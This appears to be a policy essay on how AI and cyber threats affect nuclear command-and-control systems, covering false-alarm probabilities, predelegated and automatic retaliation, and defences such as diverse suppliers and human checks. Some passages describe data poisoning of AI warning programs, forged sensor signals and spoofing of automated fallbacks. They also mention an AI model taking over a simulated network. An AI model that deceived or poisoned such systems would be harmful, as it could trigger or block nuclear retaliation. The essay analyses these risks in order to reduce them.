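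In 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight as missile launches, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. If he had reported the warning as real, they might have ordered a nuclear attack. No intruder caused this alarm or the one Brzezinski received, and a few minutes' delay or doubt helped both men. A government that expects its communications links to fail will want to act without that delay.

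A state that fears losing command might turn to AI to analyse warning data faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that engineers would have to train such software on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and that an enemy might hack or deceive it. Officers who trusted it too much would be less likely to recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did. The article also gives some reason for optimism, since militaries want systems that work and leaders want to keep control of nuclear decisions. But this reason is weakest for a state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike, because it has the most to gain from a faster system.

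### What tampering does to an alarm

Leaders should trust an alarm more when an attack was already likely and when the system rarely raises false alarms. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance of an alarm on a day without an attack. The chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose, as an illustration not based on any country's system, that *p* is 1 in 1,000, *d* is 99 per cent and *f* is 1 in 10,000. A million such days would produce about 990 alarms from real attacks and 100 false ones, so an alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. If tampering raised the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100, there would be nearly 10,000 false alarms, and an alarm would be only about 9 per cent likely to be real.

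| Chance of attack that day | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 92% |

A daily risk of 1 in 1,000 implies a serious crisis. In ordinary peacetime, nearly all alarms would be false, even from the untampered system. In an extreme crisis, with a daily risk of 1 in 10, an alarm from the compromised system would seem as trustworthy as one from the untampered system did at 1 in 1,000. Leaders would therefore be more inclined to believe a forged alarm the more they already feared an attack.

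Officers can lose much of their confidence in an alarm merely by suspecting that someone has tampered with the warning system. If they see a 10 per cent chance of tampering, and think it equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, they should consider an alarm only 48 per cent likely to be real, down from 91 per cent. A rival's reputation for AI-assisted hacking could create that much doubt even if the rival had never broken into the system.

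A second sensor can restore confidence. If a radar with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the compromised satellites independently reports the attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 per cent back to 91. But in the American case the radars need about ten minutes, and a state that fears losing its command links may feel it cannot wait. The radar would also add nothing if an intruder had reached the centre that processes both sets of data and could forge both reports.

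Whether to launch also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *F* be the loss from launching on a false alarm and *W* the loss from failing to launch during a real attack. If an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real, launching is the better choice when *W* is more than about a tenth of *F*. If it is only 9 per cent likely to be real, *W* has to be more than about ten times *F*.

A state with hidden submarines and reliable links has a small *W*, because it can still retaliate later. If it expects to lose those links, *W* grows and launching quickly becomes more attractive. The same cyber threat makes its warnings harder to trust, even as it strengthens the motive to act on them. Solving both problems would take more reliable sensors as well as links that could survive an attack, since neither substitutes for the other.

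An attacker might try to cause repeated false alarms so that the laggard's officers would ignore a real one. That would be reckless, because any false alarm could prompt the launch the attacker wanted to prevent.

### Accurate missiles, missile defence and AI

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement and urges governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly suggests that governments may turn to launch on warning if they fear losing an AI-accelerated conventional war before they can make a considered decision. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern what AI might lead governments to do, and plans for prompt retaliation and launch on warning long predate AI-enabled warfare.

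American planners became interested in launch on warning because Soviet missiles threatened bombers on their runways and, later, silos. The Russian conditions date from 2020 and 2024, and the Pentagon described China's progress in 2025. All of this happened before April 2026, when an AI model first took over one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Governments could have foreseen this capability, but they would have needed unusual foresight to pursue launch on warning mainly because of it.

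*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that China is expanding its arsenal mainly out of fear for the survival of a small force facing American counterforce weapons and missile defences. The arsenal has more than doubled from about 290 warheads in 2019, but Zhang dates the decision on its new scale to the military reforms of 2015–16. Chinese authors have an incentive to present the build-up as defensive, but the dates alone make AI an unlikely cause. Silos in known positions are also vulnerable to accurate missiles, which gives China a reason to launch on warning whether or not it trusts its command links.

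Missile defence also strengthens the incentive to launch on warning. In the earlier example, the laggard could retaliate with 55 warheads if it waited or 150 if it launched at once. A defence that stopped nine in ten would let through about five or six of the 55, or 15 of the 150. Russia's 2024 list of military risks includes missile defence, precision weapons, hypersonic weapons and strike systems in space, but not cyber attack or AI. The condition on disrupted retaliation shows that Moscow worries about its command system, but not necessarily about cyber attack, since an accurate conventional missile could also damage that system.

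But cyber attack is hard to separate from these older threats. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) notes that damage limitation in American planning can also mean disabling an enemy's weapons by non-kinetic means. A cyber attack would mainly delay retaliation until accurate missiles already on their way could arrive. AI would make that delay more likely, which would strengthen an old reason for launching early.

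The United States has said how it would react if it were the laggard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) said that a breakthrough leaving American nuclear forces or their command system highly vulnerable would "dramatically affect" force requirements, policy and posture. It did not say that the United States would choose launch on warning, and the changes could have included buying more submarines or better communications links instead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the choice will depend on a state's confidence in its second strike, with the most confident states taking the fewest risks. This fits the United States, which has many submarines at sea and says it does not depend on launching under attack, and China, which has fewer weapons safe from attack and is building the ability to launch under attack.

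American policy may soon provide a partial test of these explanations. The Pentagon began a nuclear strategy review in 2026, and its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, reportedly wants to give damage limitation less weight. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that the damage-limitation requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis, so dropping it would reduce the danger. If they kept shortening their response times after the United States had visibly dropped the requirement, fear for their command links would become a better explanation. Golden Dome would still complicate the test, because it gives both countries a separate reason to launch as many missiles as possible before an American strike could destroy them.

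## Delegated and automatic retaliation

A government that expects to lose its command links can launch early or arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its involvement. Predelegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. In automatic retaliation, a preset rule triggers a nuclear response, or releases the authority to launch, if the leadership or its links are lost.

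Delegated and automatic retaliation can both make a crisis safer, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. But they also allow someone or something other than the leader to start a nuclear war.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who then decides |
|---|---|---|
| US instructions to Strategic Air Command | A confirmed nuclear attack on the United States and no contact with the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A senior commander |
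| British letters of last resort | A captain's judgement that the British state no longer exists | The captain, guided by the prime minister's letter |
| Soviet Perimeter system | Signs of a nuclear explosion and no link to the leadership, once someone has switched the system on | By most accounts, an officer in a bunker |
| North Korean law of 2022 | An attack that endangers the command system | Unclear |
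| North Korean constitution, Article 89 | Kim Jong Un's decision to delegate | The state nuclear command organisation |

### American predelegation

President Eisenhower began giving commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, starting with air defence against attackers over American territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. William Burr, who runs the archive's nuclear project, says Eisenhower's guidelines of May 1957 were the basis for the more detailed instructions the president approved in late 1959. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that presidents up to Reagan also delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

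The instructions limited what commanders could do. A February 1957 draft restricted them to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use immediately to the president (The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*). The version for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, covered a case in which a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred" and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). Censors have removed the text describing what the commander could then do. The Atlantic commander had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*), a safeguard that does not work for missiles.

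The United States kept its predelegation of nuclear release authority secret for decades. The National Security Archive published the first documentary evidence in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) and the instructions themselves in a later release (2001). Predelegation can still lead to retaliation when it is secret, but it cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it.

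No American commander ever used this authority to launch a weapon, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Thirty years without an unauthorised launch are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of nearly 10 per cent a year that one would occur.

The number of people who hold such authority affects survivability and control differently. In the illustration below, each commander has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack with a working link to some weapons, and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of launching without good cause. These chances are independent.

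| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one can retaliate | Chance of a wrongful launch within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 88% | 9% |
| 5 | 97% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 26% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 45% |

The first few commanders greatly increase survivability, but after about five, each additional one adds risk and almost no survivability. If a flaw cut off all the commanders at once, the middle column would be too optimistic, but the last column would not change.

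A government can reduce the risk by delegating authority only in a crisis. Unlike standing authority, this requires a message to get through before the links fail, and a surprise attack on the links could block it.

### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes the same letter by hand four times, once for each missile submarine, and each submarine keeps its copy in a safe. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain and putting the submarine under an ally's command. The crew needs no code from London to unlock the missiles, so it can carry out the letter's instructions without a working communications link.

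The captain of a British missile submarine opens the prime minister's letter of last resort only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state. The captain reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. These checks can take days, so if a transmitter breaks, the captain can keep waiting rather than open the letter.

Britain's arrangement depends on the discipline of its submarine crews, who could physically launch without permission at any time, although several people would have to cooperate. The prime minister also has to write the letter without knowing who will attack, and a captain who has lost all contact with London may not know who did.

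### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, someone first had to switch the system on. It then used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership, and if there was none, it passed launch authority to a relatively junior official in a protected bunker.

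Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, gives a different account in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, in which Perimeter automatically launches a command missile. This missile carries a transmitter instead of a warhead and sends the firing order to all surviving land-based and submarine missiles. In both accounts a preset rule replaces the leader's order, but they differ on whether a person can still refuse. Most descriptions include the bunker official, and the command missile could be how that official's order reaches the forces.

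That official matters a great deal for safety because he might doubt the sensors, as Petrov did in 1983. But he would also be alone with evidence that his country's leaders were dead, and Schwartz and Horowitz warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion without questioning it. The Soviet program VRYAN had already shown how a computer can reinforce its users' fears. It estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mainly data that fitted their suspicions, and its results contributed to the decision to raise the readiness of Soviet nuclear forces during a NATO exercise in 1983.

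### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea, a more likely laggard than Britain or Russia, has set out its arrangements in two published texts that news reports often confuse. The first, a law of September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons and creates a command organisation to assist him. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reported that this provision was new and saw it as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership. South Korea openly plans for such strikes.

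Specialists disagree about what "automatically" means here.

- 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from a website that analyses North Korea, interprets it as an order that Kim prepares in advance, for set weapons and set targets. People would still transmit it, but the surviving leaders would not be expected to review it, and nobody would inherit Kim's authority.
- Lee also thinks it would be going too far to infer predelegation. He expects North Korea to try to build something like Perimeter in the long run.
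- Ankit Panda, an American specialist on nuclear weapons, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

The analysis in 38 North also explains why a dictator might prefer a prepared order to the alternatives. Naming a successor could create a rival, and the successor might choose not to retaliate to save himself. Giving generals conditional authority would require Kim to trust them, and he has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did. He could limit the risk by delegating only short-range weapons to front-line units and keeping control of the long-range missiles himself. A prepared order lets him avoid sharing power, but the whole deterrent then depends on one person and one procedure, which gives an enemy a strong reason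 to attack both.

North Korea's law sets an unusually broad condition for retaliation. It requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger", whereas Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion and the American instructions required a confirmed nuclear attack. A conventional air strike would meet the North Korean condition, and on a plain reading so would a cyber attack that killed nobody.

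### North Korea's 2026 constitution

The second text is the revised constitution, which South Korea's government made public in early May 2026. Under Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, North Korea's top state body, and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. That translation comes from the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). The institute's commentary once uses "should" instead of "may", but The Korea Times (2026) also describes delegation as optional.

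North Korea posted the full text of its revised constitution on an official website in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) found that the text confirmed the earlier reports. The text also matched the version South Korea had obtained, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

Much of the press reported otherwise in May. The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026), an agency report, claimed that the new constitution required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim. Its evidence was the "automatically and immediately" sentence, which the report itself attributed to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law. Fox News presented the same sentence as an update, but it had been public since 2022, and Article 89 contains nothing like it.

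It is harder to say whether Article 89 changed anything. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* says it is "highly probable" that the article only made existing plans public, and traces delegated authority back to the 2022 law. But the same website's 2022 analysis found no sign in that law of any transfer of authority. The institute's view fits the published texts better, since under the 2022 law the command organisation assists Kim rather than acting in his place. But 38 North may well be right that secret plans already existed, because a state that feared decapitation in 2022 is unlikely to have waited four years to make them.

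Some South Korean experts instead stressed that the article keeps control with Kim. Huh (2026), in *North Korea's new constitution deepens split with Seoul*, quotes a former intelligence official who described Kim's right to use nuclear weapons as exclusive. That right can be exclusive even if the article allows delegation, as long as Kim alone decides whether to delegate.

The reported link to Iran is an inference. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of his advisers before North Korea's parliament met in March. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, called this "the wake-up call" for Pyongyang, though he added that the policy might already have existed. The timing and motive fit, but 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026) points out that the text combines revisions from October 2024, January 2025 and March 2026. Kim may therefore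 have approved the delegation clause before Khamenei's death, since South Korea's plans to attack the North's leadership would already have given him enough reason to do so.

Delegation would not solve North Korea's communications problem. The Institute for the Study of War notes that launchers hiding in remote areas could lose contact with any central command, including the organisation that receives Kim's authority. If that organisation works from the same place as Kim, one attack could cut both off from the launchers.

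### What a fallback does to an attacker's odds

In the earlier example of eight routes with a shared flaw, the attacker blocked the launch order 72 per cent of the time, leaving a 28 per cent risk of retaliation. If the laggard has a fallback that works half the time when the order is blocked, the risk rises to 64 per cent. If retaliation would destroy ten cities, the expected loss rises from 2.8 cities to 6.4.

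Better AI does little to help an attacker who concentrates on the links. Raising the chance of blocking them from 72 to 99 per cent would only cut the risk of retaliation from 64 to about 50 per cent, because retaliation would then depend almost entirely on whether the fallback worked. To bring the risk below 1 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping the order and the same chance of stopping the fallback.

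The fallback also weakens the temptation to strike first in a crisis. Without it, a leader who expected no gain from war might still attack if they believed the rival was more than 28 per cent likely to strike first. The fallback raises that threshold to 64 per cent. Cutting the links could also set off the retaliation that the attack was meant to prevent.

A fallback deters an attack only if the attacker knows about it, which is why some vulnerable teams in the 2023 war game wanted to announce theirs. If the laggard's fallback and the attacker's exploit both stay secret, the attacker will underestimate the danger of war and the laggard will not understand why its threats are failing.

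### Launching after a mere fault

The safest fallbacks require more than lost contact with the leadership before they act. Suppose, for illustration, that on any day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fault cuts off the leadership for long enough to count as lost contact, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that sensors falsely register a nuclear explosion. A fallback that required only lost contact would have about a two in three chance of acting by mistake within 30 years. If it required both events on the same day, and they were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 90,000.

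But a single event, such as a heavy conventional bombardment or an intrusion into both systems, might cut the links and also cause false sensor readings. If only one in a thousand losses of links did so, the chance of both happening together would rise a hundredfold, to about 1 in 900. The calculation also assumes peacetime. In a conventional war, an enemy may destroy shared radio stations in the first days, which would permanently meet one of the two conditions.

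A longer delay before a fallback acts also makes a false trigger less likely. The Wyoming crews took about 45 minutes to isolate their fault in 2010. A fallback that waited ten minutes would have acted during that outage, but one that waited a day would not. However, a lagging state whose missiles could be destroyed in half an hour needs a fast trigger, because a slower one would act too late to launch them.

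A human who makes the final launch decision can catch some errors, but has very little information to go on after losing contact with the capital. In 2022 analysts warned that delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis would raise the chance of "a catastrophic miscalculation", according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. Full automation removes human error, but it also removes the human doubt that could stop a mistaken launch.

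### Are automated threats more credible?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes people take a nuclear threat more seriously. Their British participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Everyone first read a version with no explicit nuclear threat. In later versions, Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In some of these he kept control of the decision, and in others an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order.

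An explicit threat had a clear effect in the first experiment, whether or not it was automated. The share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows the added effect of automation.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
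|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accident | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, participants were told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two omitted this because a real system might have an override, and the omission made them harder tests. In the third, each member of parliament read all three versions of the threat. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit one and 39 per cent after the automated one, so explicitness raised their estimates more than automation did.

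Oddly, the politicians became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that they may have been less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The 9-point difference amounts to about ten people, and the paper calls the effects "meaningful but modest".

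The experiments concern a different problem from the laggard's. Putin's threat in the scenario was hard to believe because carrying it out would have been irrational, and automation made it more believable by taking the choice away from him. The laggard's problem is that an attacker who has broken into its command system doubts that the laggard can retaliate, though few people doubt that a government would want to after a nuclear attack. An automated system can remove the attacker's doubt only if it survives the same intrusion.

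Real governments would also lack the confirmation that the participants received. A state has an incentive to claim an automated system it does not have, and a state that does have one can hardly prove it by sharing the code, because an enemy could search the code for weaknesses. Schwartz and Horowitz think an unproven claim could still deter an opponent, since even a modest chance that it is true may make the opponent cautious.

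### Could an attacker disable the fallback too?

An automated fallback can fail like any other part of NC3. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers might trigger an automated system to start a war, or disable it so that a first strike would go unanswered. A system like Perimeter has at least three parts that an attacker might try to spoof or disable: the sensors, the check on whether the leaders are still in contact, and the link that carries the final order. An attacker would want the system to register no attack, but a mistake could start the launch instead.

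Perimeter reportedly uses fixed rules, and rules of this kind are simple enough for its owners to check thoroughly. Replacing them with machine learning would make the system harder for its operators to understand, which Schwartz and Horowitz list among the risks of automation. It could also make a hidden change harder to notice.

Britain's orders for retaliation are in a letter locked in a safe aboard each submarine, where they can't be hacked. To prevent retaliation by cyber attack, an attacker would have to sabotage the submarine or its missiles, or fake the radio broadcasts that show Britain is still functioning for as long as the submarine stayed at sea. Officers with predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons are nearly as hard to stop by cyber attack if they already hold the codes and are close to the weapons. If they depend on a radio network to pass on their orders, the attacker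 can target that network.

The attacker would also struggle to learn whether it had succeeded. It cannot rehearse against a fallback that stays switched off in peacetime, and it may not know how many fallbacks exist. This gives the laggard a reason to build several simple ones with no outside connections. But such a fallback cannot receive an order to stop, so a government that wanted to end the war, or had discovered that the alarm was false, could not call off the launch.

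## Protecting command systems and agreeing not to attack them

Fallbacks that allow a nuclear launch without the leadership may lead to a launch by mistake. A government that fears for its NC3 can instead make its launch orders harder to block. Most ways of doing this need no advanced AI, and some are cheap.

### Different suppliers, simple backups

Buying parts from several suppliers makes it less likely that one flaw will stop every launch order. How much this helps depends on how hard each link is to block. Suppose a laggard has eight links, any of which can carry the order. For each supplier, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of knowing a flaw that disables every link with that supplier's parts. The attacker can also try to block the remaining links one by one. The table shows the attacker's chance of stopping the order.

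| Suppliers | Attacker blocks each remaining link 90% of the time | Attacker blocks each remaining link 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 28% |
| 4 | 67% | 15% |
| 8 | 66% | 10% |

Having many kinds of links achieves little if the links are weak, so a laggard should strengthen a few before paying for more kinds. Each new supplier also means more spare parts, more training and more work to make the equipment compatible. A state under sanctions may have few suppliers.

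Adding one simple backup that shares nothing with the other links can help more than adding seven suppliers. If the attacker can block the backup only three times in ten, adding it to the weak single-supplier network cuts the attacker's chance of success from 72 to 21 per cent. A buried cable, an old analogue radio or a courier with sealed orders might work, and a poor state can afford all three. But couriers are slow and cannot reach a submarine at sea, and somebody could misuse any extra way of sending an order.

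A state can also take apart a random sample of its components to check for sabotage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose this for AI chips that rival states have to trust. Testing one chip in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Sampling works even better for a nuclear force, because an attacker who wants to stop every missile has to sabotage nearly every copy of a part. If 180 of 200 copies were sabotaged, the chance that a random sample of five would include none of them is less than 1 in 100,000. The main difficulty is recognising sabotage in the parts that are examined.

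Aarne and Petrie also suggest running every operation through two processors from rival suppliers and locking the device if the results differ. Locking is safe for an AI chip, but a locked launch system is what an attacker wants. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of controlling each processor, independently. If both processors must agree, the attacker has a 51 per cent chance of being able to block an order and a 9 per cent chance of being able to forge one. If either processor is enough, these figures are reversed. A majority vote among three processors makes both chances 22 per cent. The choice of design therefore depends on whether a government fears a blocked order or a forged one more.

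### Verified software and separate networks

A state without advanced AI can still use machine-checked software. It could start from existing open-source programs such as the seL4 kernel, because checking a finished proof is far easier than producing one. Distrust of foreign software might stop it, however. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and officials in Moscow or Pyongyang would probably suspect that foreign software had been deliberately weakened too.

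Even with better software and hardware, staff remain exposed. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and listed attacks on the people who run nuclear forces among the main new dangers. AI and commercial data could help an attacker find these people and then deceive or blackmail them. Two-person rules help reduce this risk and cost little.

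Separating nuclear from conventional networks removes paths that an intruder could follow from an ordinary military office into NC3. It also gives an enemy in a conventional war less reason to attack nuclear systems. But it requires a second set of satellites, radars and transmitters. A laggard could probably afford separate computers and cables on its own territory, but not a second constellation of satellites. If the separate network has only a few hubs, separation also makes it easier for an attacker to identify targets.

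The United States is moving towards more integration. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that integrating NC3 is one of the five lines of effort in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the US plan for linking the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. The plan would give commanders a fuller picture sooner, but it would also increase the entanglement that worries Acton and Talmadge.

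### Modernising the American system

The United States is replacing much of its NC3. Hays describes new ground systems for the next missile-warning satellites, new protected communications satellites, and a $13 billion contract to replace the E-4B, the aircraft from which a president could command the forces in a nuclear war. Digital equipment is faster and can make the network more resilient, but the network loses the protection that unconnected analogue equipment gave.

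Many of the critical sites are also clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, so a single attack, or even a natural disaster, could damage several of them together. One idea is to replace the few large command aircraft with smaller ones, drones or satellites, so that losing any one would matter less. Hays cites a 2008 official review that warned such changes could leave gaps in coverage. He also thinks too many organisations share responsibility for the programme, although Strategic Command is formally in charge.

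Shaw and colleagues want modernisation to emphasise innovation instead of replacing Cold War systems with newer versions, and to draw more on commercial companies. That could produce better sensors and more links, but it could also fill NC3 with components that thousands of other customers use and that an attacker can buy and study.

### AI in warning systems

Computers have filtered American missile-warning data since the first large radars of the Cold War. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 specialists, reports that the United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine warning data and is probably exploring machine learning. Much of the system is too old to run newer AI. The participants knew of no official guidance or metrics for judging where AI belongs in NC3. According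 to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, work on AI for the cyber defence of NC3 continues, but the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that better software could sort warning data faster and help officers check it. Leaders might then have more time to decide. But the gain is limited, because software can't make missiles come within radar range any sooner. Some workshop participants feared that faster analysis would just lead people to decide faster. Others pointed out that a government can gain time without AI, for example by changing its doctrine. A president willing to ride out an attack gains far more time than software could provide.

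AI also gives an attacker new ways to deceive. An attacker could tamper with the data used to train a warning program so that it overlooks certain signals, which is called data poisoning, or design false signals that exploit the program's weaknesses. Hays therefore puts resilience ahead of speed and recommends that teams acting as the enemy test any AI in NC3.

He rates the use of AI for maintenance schedules and training simulators as low-risk, and launch-on-warning assessments from a program that nobody can explain as high-risk. AI that reroutes messages around jamming falls in between. It could keep orders flowing when human operators would be too slow, but it might also bypass someone who is supposed to take part in the decision.

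### What a human in the loop can catch

Most governments respond to these dangers by keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve any use of nuclear weapons. This prevents a machine from launching on its own authority, but it does not protect against false information, because the person may know only what the machine has reported. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, said that the greatest risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", not from AI with authority over the weapons. Shanahan is a retired general and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

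*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran after an analyst using AI wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error came to light, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war". It is not publicly known how the analyst used AI, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed to the mistake. Schneider told Keating that there were always bad analysts, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident without knowing where the data came from.

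The boarding did not go ahead, so the safeguards worked. But the people involved presumably had hours or days to find the mistake, while a president facing a missile warning has minutes. Petrov also had a reason to doubt the 1983 alarm, because an American first strike with only five missiles made little sense, but a competent forger would fake a more believable number.

A human check is useful only if the person can independently test what the machine reports. Suppose that an officer who can see a second sensor directly rejects nine forged alarms in ten, while one who sees only an AI summary rejects one in ten. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the second lets through nine times as many forgeries. A laggard could afford the better arrangement, which requires a sensor display that bypasses the AI software, and officers who regularly practise without the AI.

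The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews of how its systems could fail, now including the effects of AI. A government can do this alone and in secret, so it doesn't need to trust a rival. Such reviews can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain, because no model or simulation captures the whole of NC3 in a real crisis, as Shanahan wrote in 2025.

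### Official positions in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. He also said his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Congress had already stated in that year's defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's order.

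Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By early 2025 four of the five main nuclear powers had made similar political statements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, but they had not agreed on what human control means in practice. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* reported in November 2026 that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may have no way to verify that humans control each other's weapons.

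Kimball considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment and build automatic "firebreaks" into their command systems to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to report regularly on how they use AI and submit to independent audits. He accuses the Trump administration of failing to engage constructively with Russia or China since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without agreeing on a document.

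In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China repeated that it would keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires and would not use them first (Liang, 2026). Rivals will judge that promise partly by the missiles China is putting into its new silos.

All these statements concern what a state does with its own weapons. None is a promise not to interfere with another state's NC3, and such a promise would be hard to reconcile with the American goal of defeating missiles "prior to launch".

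### A pledge not to attack NC3

Nuclear-armed states could promise not to disrupt or falsify each other's NC3. A broader promise would rule out entering it at all, even to spy. There are partial precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement has no expiry date. New START prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance, but that prohibition ended with the treaty.

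The main objection is that neither side could verify such a pledge. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors have relied on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25, which was allowed. No similar measurement exists for a hidden intruder in a network. To confirm that a network was clean, inspectors would need to search it, and no government would let a rival's experts study its NC3 so closely.

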